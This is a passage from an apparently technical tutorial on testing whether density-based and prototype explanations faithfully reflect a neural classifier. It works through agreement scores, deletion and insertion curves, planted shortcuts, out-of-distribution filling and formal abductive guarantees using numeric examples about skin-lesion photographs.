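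Gautam and colleagues also used LRP, which traces relevance backwards through a network, to make heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each model in 100 test images per dataset. The KMEx heatmaps were much closer to the original network's than were those of three prototype models with their own training procedures. They acknowledge that this is expected, because most of the calculation behind both sets of heatmaps takes place in the layers that KMEx leaves unchanged.

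The paper describes KMEx as "not a post-hoc explainability method per se", because it produces a new model that predicts using prototypes the original network did not contain. Boubekki and Clemmensen call such explanations post-hoc, even though Boubekki worked on both papers. Both descriptions can be right, depending on which model makes the decision. If a hospital replaces its network's final layer with KMEx, the nearest centroid determines the diagnosis, and agreement with the old network only measures how many diagnoses will change. If the hospital keeps the old network and uses KMEx to explain it, every disagreement is a case that KMEx cannot explain. High accuracy is enough to justify replacing the layer, but using KMEx to explain the old network also requires high agreement.

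### Equal outputs and different reasons

Two models can agree perfectly and still rely on different things. Suppose a network's last embedding has two coordinates. The first, z₁, increases with the darkness of a mole, and the second, z₂, increases with how clearly a ruler is visible. The final layer calculates the log odds of "malignant" as 4z₂, without using z₁.

In all the available photographs, doctors placed rulers beside the dark moles, and z₁ equals z₂. The centre of the malignant examples is (1, 1) and that of the benign ones is (−1, −1). If the analyst gives both classes a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the explanation model's log-likelihood ratio is

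2z₁ + 2z₂

When the two coordinates are the same, this equals 4z₂. The models therefore give identical log odds, and so the same label, for every test photograph, including the classifier's errors and the borderline cases. But splitting the ratio by feature would attribute half of the evidence to darkness, which the network gives no weight.

The two models disagree about a very dark mole without a ruler, at (2, −1). The network gives "malignant" log odds of −4, a probability of 2 per cent, while the explanation model gives it log odds of 2, a probability of 88 per cent. A test on photographs with different lighting would not reveal this disagreement if those photographs also showed rulers only beside dark moles.

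Chlenski and colleagues found a similar gap between outputs and reasons in practice. They deleted one sentence at a time from the text given to eleven language models and measured how much the log odds changed. Between pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the original log odds, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Some of the gap comes from pooling questions with different answers. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", the figures for outputs and sentence deletions were nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.43. These correlations are all still far from 1, so the sentences that mattered to one model are an unreliable guide to which ones mattered to another, even when the models' answers usually match.

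These language models did not share an embedding, whereas an explanation model usually uses the classifier's, which makes high agreement easier to reach. If the network's layers place a cat among the dogs, the final layer and the nearest centroid will probably both output "dog", so the models share many errors. Training also tends to leave wide gaps between the classes. Suppose two equally common classes have centres ten standard deviations apart on one axis. A boundary three standard deviations from one centre and a boundary three from the other would still agree on more than 99.8 per cent of inputs. Almost any reasonable rule would agree closely with the classifier, so a high score mainly reflects how well the network has separated the classes.

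An explanation model does not always agree closely with the classifier. When Gautam and colleagues replaced k-means with a version that repeatedly splits a group in two, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3 to 51.1 per cent, so agreement with the network could be at most 65.5 per cent. Measuring agreement can therefore rule out a poor explanation model. To judge a good one, the analyst should compare its agreement with that of a very simple rule on the same embedding, such as one centroid per class. If the two score about the same, agreement is no reason to prefer the more elaborate densities or their prototypes.

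Geirhos and colleagues use Quicksort and Mergesort to illustrate that similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to work in the same way. The two algorithms turn any list into the same sorted list by different steps. If two classifiers agreed on every possible input, changing a feature would affect both decisions alike, even if the classifiers used different steps. But a test set contains only a small share of possible inputs, and in the mole example it lacks the dark moles without rulers that would distinguish the two models.

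## Testing the explanation by intervention

If a hospital has no photographs of dark moles without rulers, the analyst can make some by editing the rulers out. Such edits test faithfulness more directly than agreement does. If the explanation correctly identifies the feature the classifier relies on, changing that feature should change the classifier's output by roughly the amount the explanation model predicts, and changing anything else should leave the output almost the same.

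In the last example, the network's log odds of "malignant" were 4z₂, where z₂ measures how visible the ruler is. The explanation model's log-likelihood ratio was 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ measures how dark the mole is. A dark mole with a ruler is at (z₁, z₂) = (1, 1).

| Edit | New position | Change in the network's log odds | Change in the explanation model's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ruler | (1, −1) | −8 | −4 |
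| Make the mole paler | (−1, 1) | 0 | −4 |
| Do both | (−1, −1) | −8 | −8 |

An intervention is informative only if it separates features that occur together in the data. Either edit alone does this and reveals the mistake. Making both edits turns one kind of ordinary photograph into the other, and because the two models agree on ordinary photographs, the mistake doesn't show.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reviews a score for such comparisons called infidelity, the average squared difference between predicted and actual changes. Here infidelity is 16 for either single edit and 0 for the combined one, so the score depends heavily on which edits the analyst tries. Likelihood explanations suit this test because a log-likelihood ratio directly predicts changes in log odds. Most explanations are less specific.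 Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and these readings need different tests.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how fast the classifier's confidence falls as the analyst removes the most important parts of an input. With a density-based explanation, the test has four steps.

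1. Divide the photograph into regions.
2. Blank out one region at a time, recompute the embedding, and record how far the explanation model's log-likelihood ratio falls. Rank the regions by this fall.
3. Starting again from the full photograph, remove the regions one after another in that order, and run the target classifier after each removal.
4. Plot the probability of the original class against the share of regions removed, and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

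The ranking comes from the explanation model and the curve from the target classifier.

Suppose a photograph has four regions: the mole, a ruler, some hair and bare skin. The network's log odds of "malignant" are −2 for a blank image. The ruler adds 3, the mole 1, the hair 0.5 and the skin nothing, so the full photograph has log odds of 2.5. The explanation model wrongly ranks the mole first, followed by the ruler, hair and skin.

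| Regions removed | Explanation's order, per cent | Best order (ruler first), per cent | Average of all orders, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 37.8 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 54.3 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The analyst calculates the area by adding the values, with the first and last halved, and dividing by the number of steps. For the explanation's order, this gives (46.2 + 81.8 + 18.2 + 11.9 + 6.0)/4, or 41 per cent.

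Removing features in the explanation's order does much better than removing them in a random order, even though the explanation gets the main reason wrong. The mistake shows only at the first removal, where the explanation's choice does worse than a random one. As with PCX's deletion scores, the start of the curve matters more than the total area.

In the insertion test, the analyst starts from a blank image and adds regions from most to least important, so a larger area is better. In the example, the area is 0.65 for the explanation and 0.76 for the best order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. The difference is 0.24 for the explanation and 0.46 for the best order. It averages zero over random orders, because inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order.

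### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An explanation often names a few regions without ranking the rest. The two scores from the ProtoSurE comparison suit this case. With p as the classifier's probability for the original class, they are

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the named regions)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(named regions alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the named regions. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, since a low score means those regions support the prediction without the rest.

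| Named regions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Ruler | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Mole and ruler | 0.74 | 0.04 |

An explanation that includes both the ruler and the mole scores very well, but the scores do not show that the ruler matters three times as much. The analyst should therefore also calculate the scores for single regions.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of measuring drops in probability. By this measure, removing the ruler is a success and removing the mole is not, since the network still outputs "malignant" with a probability of 82 per cent. The count is easier to interpret, but it would leave out a fall from 92 to 55 per cent because the prediction stays the same.

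Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. If a ruler and a surgeon's pen mark are each enough to make the network output "malignant", an explanation that names only the ruler has poor comprehensiveness, because removing the ruler changes little, but excellent sufficiency, because the ruler alone supports the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. The channel-removal scores for PCX are the same kind of test and depend on the same choices.

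### Moving an embedding towards another class

The analyst can also intervene on the embedding, where the densities are. This test starts from an input's embedding z, moves it in a straight line towards a prototype p of another class, and feeds each new position to the network's remaining layers:

z(t) = z + t(p − z), with t running from 0 to 1

With equal priors, the explanation model changes class where the two likelihoods cross. If its log-likelihood ratio f is linear, this happens at

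t = f(z) / (f(z) − f(p))

In the one-axis example from the first section, where f(z) = 4.5 − 3z, the input is at 1.2 and B's prototype is at 3. The likelihoods cross at t = 0.9/(0.9 + 4.5) = 0.17, which is position 1.5. If the network's output also flips there, the densities place the boundary correctly along this line. If the output flips at t = 0.6 instead, the densities make A's region too small.

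Moving an embedding in a straight line from one class to another changes everything that distinguishes them at once, so this test can miss the same errors as the combined edit. From the malignant centre (1, 1) to the benign centre (−1, −1), both mole models flip at t = 0.5. When only the ruler coordinate moves, the network still flips at t = 0.5, but the explanation model doesn't reach the boundary until t = 1. When only darkness moves, the explanation model also reaches the boundary at t = 1, but the network's log odds stay at 4. The analyst should therefore also move the embedding along single directions, starting with the ones the explanation model weights most.

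*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a formula for a related test, in which a researcher copies part of one input's internal state into another. With log odds as the measure, it is

recovery = (log odds after copying − log odds before) / (log odds of the source input − log odds before)

Copying the ruler coordinate from a malignant example into a benign one raises the network's log odds from −4 to 4, a recovery of 1. Copying the darkness coordinate instead gives a recovery of 0. The explanation model predicts a recovery of 0.5 for each.

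These tests skip the layers before the chosen embedding, so they cannot show which visible feature produced a coordinate. Some points along the line may also not correspond to any possible photograph. Using a real example's embedding as the endpoint helps, but the points in between can still be unrealistic.

### Randomising the weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers should change the explanation of the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding that some methods gave similar explanations for trained and randomised networks. The pictures these methods produced for randomised networks could still look coherent, so a plausible picture is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network.

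To test a density-based explanation, the analyst randomises a copy of the network layer by layer, starting from the last. After each layer, they repeat the whole procedure, from embeddings to prototypes, and compare the new prototypes and likelihood ratios with the old ones.

Randomising the final layer exposes a common weakness. If the analyst fits the densities to the last embedding and groups the examples by true class, neither step uses the final layer, so the prototypes and ratios stay the same even though the network now outputs almost arbitrary classes. Grouping the examples by predicted class fixes this, because the groups change with the predictions.

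Hanawa and colleagues tested explanations by randomising every layer of the network. Similarities between raw inputs always fail this test because they do not depend on the network. Passing shows only that an explanation does depend on it. The explanation model that gives darkness half the credit would also pass, so randomisation can only rule out bad explanations.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows the true reason for a real classifier's decision. To test an explanation against a known reason, researchers can plant a feature in the data and train a classifier to use it, as Pahde and colleagues did when they added noise to heart recordings. For the mole classifier, the test would go as follows.

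1. Add a ruler to half of the malignant training photographs and train a network on them.
2. Add rulers to test photographs to confirm that the network has learned to use them.
3. Build the explanation, and check whether the prototypes show rulers and whether the ruler gets a large share of the evidence.
4. Train a second network on photographs in which rulers are equally common in both classes. Explain it using the examples from step 1, and check that the ruler no longer gets much weight.

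Step 4 is essential for density models because only the comparison between networks shows whether the explanation reflects the classifier or the data. A density fitted to raw photographs would pass step 3 just because malignant photographs contain more rulers, even if the network did not use the rulers.

Step 2 matters because a network may not learn the planted rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in models that read text, and scored explanations only for models that followed the rules. When any one of several trigger words was enough to activate a rule, removing one word at a time worked poorly, as only 64 to 66 per cent of the words it ranked highest were real triggers, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for two methods based on Shapley values. The deletion procedure above has the same weakness if it ranks regions by blanking them out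 one at a time. Using Shapley values would reduce this weakness.

A network that resists a shortcut does not necessarily have faithful explanations, so the analyst has to measure faithfulness separately. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training method made networks more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

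The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training on natural photographs doesn't teach a network to treat a black rectangle as missing information. If the network's confidence falls when a rectangle covers the ruler, the cause may be the missing ruler or the unfamiliar rectangle. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary removal scores sometimes ranked random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

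The filling also affects which explanation scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on one image network, and their deletion ranking changed with the replacement for the removed pixels. The paper proves that this happens even with linear models. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the score three times as much for x₁ as for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Both answers are valid, but each kind of filling favours the attribution methods that measure importance in the same way.

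Insertion rankings were more stable, but for the bad reason that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. Insertion produces such images because it starts from an almost empty picture. About 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training distribution.

A method called ROAR removes the supposedly important regions from the training images and trains a new network on the result, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. It then measures how far accuracy falls. But the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class, a problem that Zheng and colleagues call information leakage. ROAR also tests a different network from the one being explained. If the original network relied on rulers, the new one could learn to use darkness instead and remain accurate, which would make the rulers look unimportant.

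Realistic replacement keeps the original network. A generative model can fill the gap with content that fits the surroundings, but Picard and colleagues show how this can fail with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the score hardly changes. Removing the dog adds snow and may raise the score. They instead generate a filling for each network, an image that makes all the inputs to the network's final layer close to zero. This filling removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data.

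Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random parts missing, then limit each test to removing no more of the image than was removed in training. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, the limit is 10 per cent, and an explanation marks 400 patches as important. The test removes a random 100 of those 400 and averages over many draws. The training masks don't depend on any explanation, which avoids the leak in ROAR and allows one copy to be used for every explanation method. To check their score, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, which gave them a known correct ranking. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did. The fine-tuned copy still differs slightly from the original classifier, so the analyst should measure how often the two agree.

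An analyst with fitted class densities can also check how typical each altered image is. Once typicality is very low, the classifier's output and the likelihood ratio both mean little, so the deletion curve is best read only up to that point. It is better still to avoid artificial filling, for instance by photographing the same mole with and without a ruler.

### Agreement between the tests

Some faithfulness scores do agree with one another. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents. Several scores based on removing features, including sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Monotonicity and a noise-based version of infidelity were unrelated to the other scores. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because scores that remove features in the same way share the same errors. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful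 method, but the tests may favour it because they also hide parts of the input.

Comparisons with a known answer are less encouraging. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated signals in which they knew the position of the pattern that separated two classes, in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They scored each explanation by how well it located the pattern and by how much the network's confidence fell when they removed the points it ranked highest. Average correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The location score favoured one class in seven of eight datasets, and the removal score favoured the other class in six.

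This does not prove that the removal score was wrong, because Baer and colleagues knew where the pattern was in the data but not which part of it the network used. If a network recognises a raised section of a signal from its edges alone, a faithful explanation would mark only the edges and get a poor location score.

A decision tree avoids uncertainty about the correct explanation because its rules are visible. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested existing fidelity scores on perfect explanations of such a tree. Even the best score was 30 per cent away from the correct value. The researchers concluded that the scores were not reliable enough for real use. However, a tree's output changes in jumps, which may make it a harder case than a neural network.

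Researchers find similar problems with written explanations from language models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness scores gave opposite results on 48 per cent of questions from one dataset, averaged over four models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a score with human judgements of whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. The probability that the score ranked a faithful example above an unfaithful one was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after researchers delete some of its steps, which makes faithful reasoning look irrelevant.

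The safest course is to test the score before using it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits a model so that the right explanation is known, then counts how often a score ranks that explanation above a wrong one. An analyst could do the same with the planted ruler, by checking whether the score ranks an explanation based on the ruler above one based on the mole. A score that does not distinguish them is no use for the real classifier. The analyst should also report results separately for each class, because an average would have hidden the conflict that Baer and colleagues found.

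### When similar embeddings look different

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader sees a different similarity from the one the network calculates. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed this with ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes.

In one experiment, researchers took photographs that the network classified correctly and chose a prototype, such as a bird's head, that it had matched to a sensible part of the image. They then added noise too faint to see, designed to make the network match that prototype elsewhere. The network matched the head prototype to a bird's stomach with a high similarity score and still output the correct species. In a larger test on 200 photographs per network, the researchers could move the match for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5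 per cent of photographs for one network and 93 per cent for another.

Someone has to design such noise, so its effect is weak evidence about ordinary use. The other experiment is more realistic. The researchers compressed the training photographs of half of the 200 species with JPEG, a common format that leaves faint traces in a picture. A hospital could create the same problem by collecting its benign and malignant photographs from different clinics. The networks learned to use the traces. Accuracy was 80 to 82 per cent on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but 45 to 50 per cent on the originals. Similarity to the prototypes also dropped sharply when the researchers removed the compression, although people could hardly see a difference.

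This amounts to a planted shortcut that the explanation failed to reveal. The prototypes showed heads and wings, so the user could not see from them that compression mattered. ProtoPNet does decide by these similarities, so the explanation was faithful as a calculation on vectors, but the pictures pointed to the wrong reason. Densities fitted to a network's embeddings have the same problem, because a high likelihood means that two embeddings are close, not that the photographs look alike.

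Hoffmann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on images with adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the stomach attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training images from all species worked better. Accuracy became nearly equal on compressed and original photographs, at 75 to 78 per cent, and the similarities became steadier, though not completely stable. Both remedies change the network, so neither can be used to explain an existing one. An analyst with an existing network can still adapt the JPEG experiment as a test, by slightly compressing, blurring or recolouring the input and warning the user if the likelihood ratio changes a lot while the picture looks the same.

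### Formal guarantees

The methods so far try some interventions and leave out countless others. A formal explanation covers all of them by stating facts about an input that are enough to guarantee the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, define such explanations for networks like ProtoPNet. An abductive latent explanation is a set of similarities between the input's embedding and the prototypes, chosen so that every input with those similarities gets the same class. In symbols, for an input v with predicted class c, a condition φ on the embedding f(x) is a valid explanation if v meets it and

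for every input x: if φ(f(x)) holds, then class(x) = c

Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The table gives the prototypes' weights and their similarities to one photograph.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
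| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet explains a decision by its strongest matches, so a user who sees only one match would read that the bird is royal because it has a royal beak. But another image could have the same similarity of 8 to the royal beak, and similarities of 6 and 7 to the two emperor prototypes. Emperor would then score higher, 137 to 115, so the royal beak does not guarantee a prediction of royal.

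The simplest algorithm for finding a sufficient set adds prototypes one at a time, from most to least similar. After each addition, it considers the worst case for the remaining similarities, which can be anywhere between zero and the lowest similarity in the set. With only the royal beak in the set, the others could be as high as 8, and emperor could win. After the algorithm adds the emperor neck patch, every remaining similarity is at most 3. In the worst case, emperor scores 81 and royal 95, so the prediction is guaranteed to be royal. This guarantee requires a prototype of the losing class, because the user has to know that the evidence for emperor is weak.

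Other versions use geometry, so that each known distance narrows the possible values of the rest. If an image patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second prototype. The algorithm adds pairs of patches and prototypes until the class is certain, then removes any pair that isn't needed to keep it certain.

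The explanations are large. The next table lists their average sizes for the prototype version and for the version that uses pairs and distances.

| Dataset | Prototypes, correct predictions | Prototypes, wrong predictions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| Oxford Pet | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
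| CUB-200 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

For wrong predictions on CUB-200, the explanation consists of all 98,000 possible pairs of 49 positions and 2,000 prototypes. That is too many to read, though the size could warn users that the prediction is unreliable. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. That seems too strong if the user takes the ten as the main evidence and not as proof, but the result does show how much such a display leaves out.

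*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) extends the method to other measures of similarity, including Gaussian densities with the same variance in every direction. A log-likelihood under such a density determines the distance to its centre, so the geometric argument still holds. With a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, the prototype method needed on average 63 prototypes for pets, 95 for birds and 257 for flowers, and took less than a second. The geometric methods ran out of time on the birds.

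The same approach could apply to an explanation model fitted after training. The method needs an encoder, prototypes and class scores that are linear in the similarities. The target classifier's layers can serve as the encoder and the class centres as the prototypes. With one Gaussian per class, each class's score is its log-likelihood plus its log prior. A mixture also qualifies if the analyst uses densities instead of their logarithms, because a mixture density is a weighted sum of component densities. If all classes share a full covariance matrix, rescaling the embedding makes the variance equal in every direction, but separate full covariances would need new mathematics.

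With one centre per class, the explanation never needs more distances than there are classes, but it may need almost that many. Suppose two classes have variance 1 in each of 512 dimensions. A typical member lies about 22.6 (the square root of 512) from its own centre. This distance alone guarantees the class only if the whole sphere of that radius around the centre lies on one side of the boundary, which requires the centres to be more than 45 apart. However, the classifier is almost perfectly accurate when the centres are only 10 apart. Adding the distance to the other centre is enough to determine the class, because the difference between the squared distances determines the likelihood ratio.

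Such a guarantee covers the explanation model, not the target classifier. If the target has a linear final layer, the analyst can also prove a bound for the target. Suppose its log odds of A over B are g(z) = w·z + b, and an embedding z lies at distance r from the centre μ of class A. Then g(z) is at least g(μ) − r × (length of w), so the target must favour A over B whenever this bound is positive. In 512 dimensions the bound will usually be negative, for the same reason as before. Knowing the distance to B's centre does not determine which class the target favours this time, because w need not point from one centre to the other.
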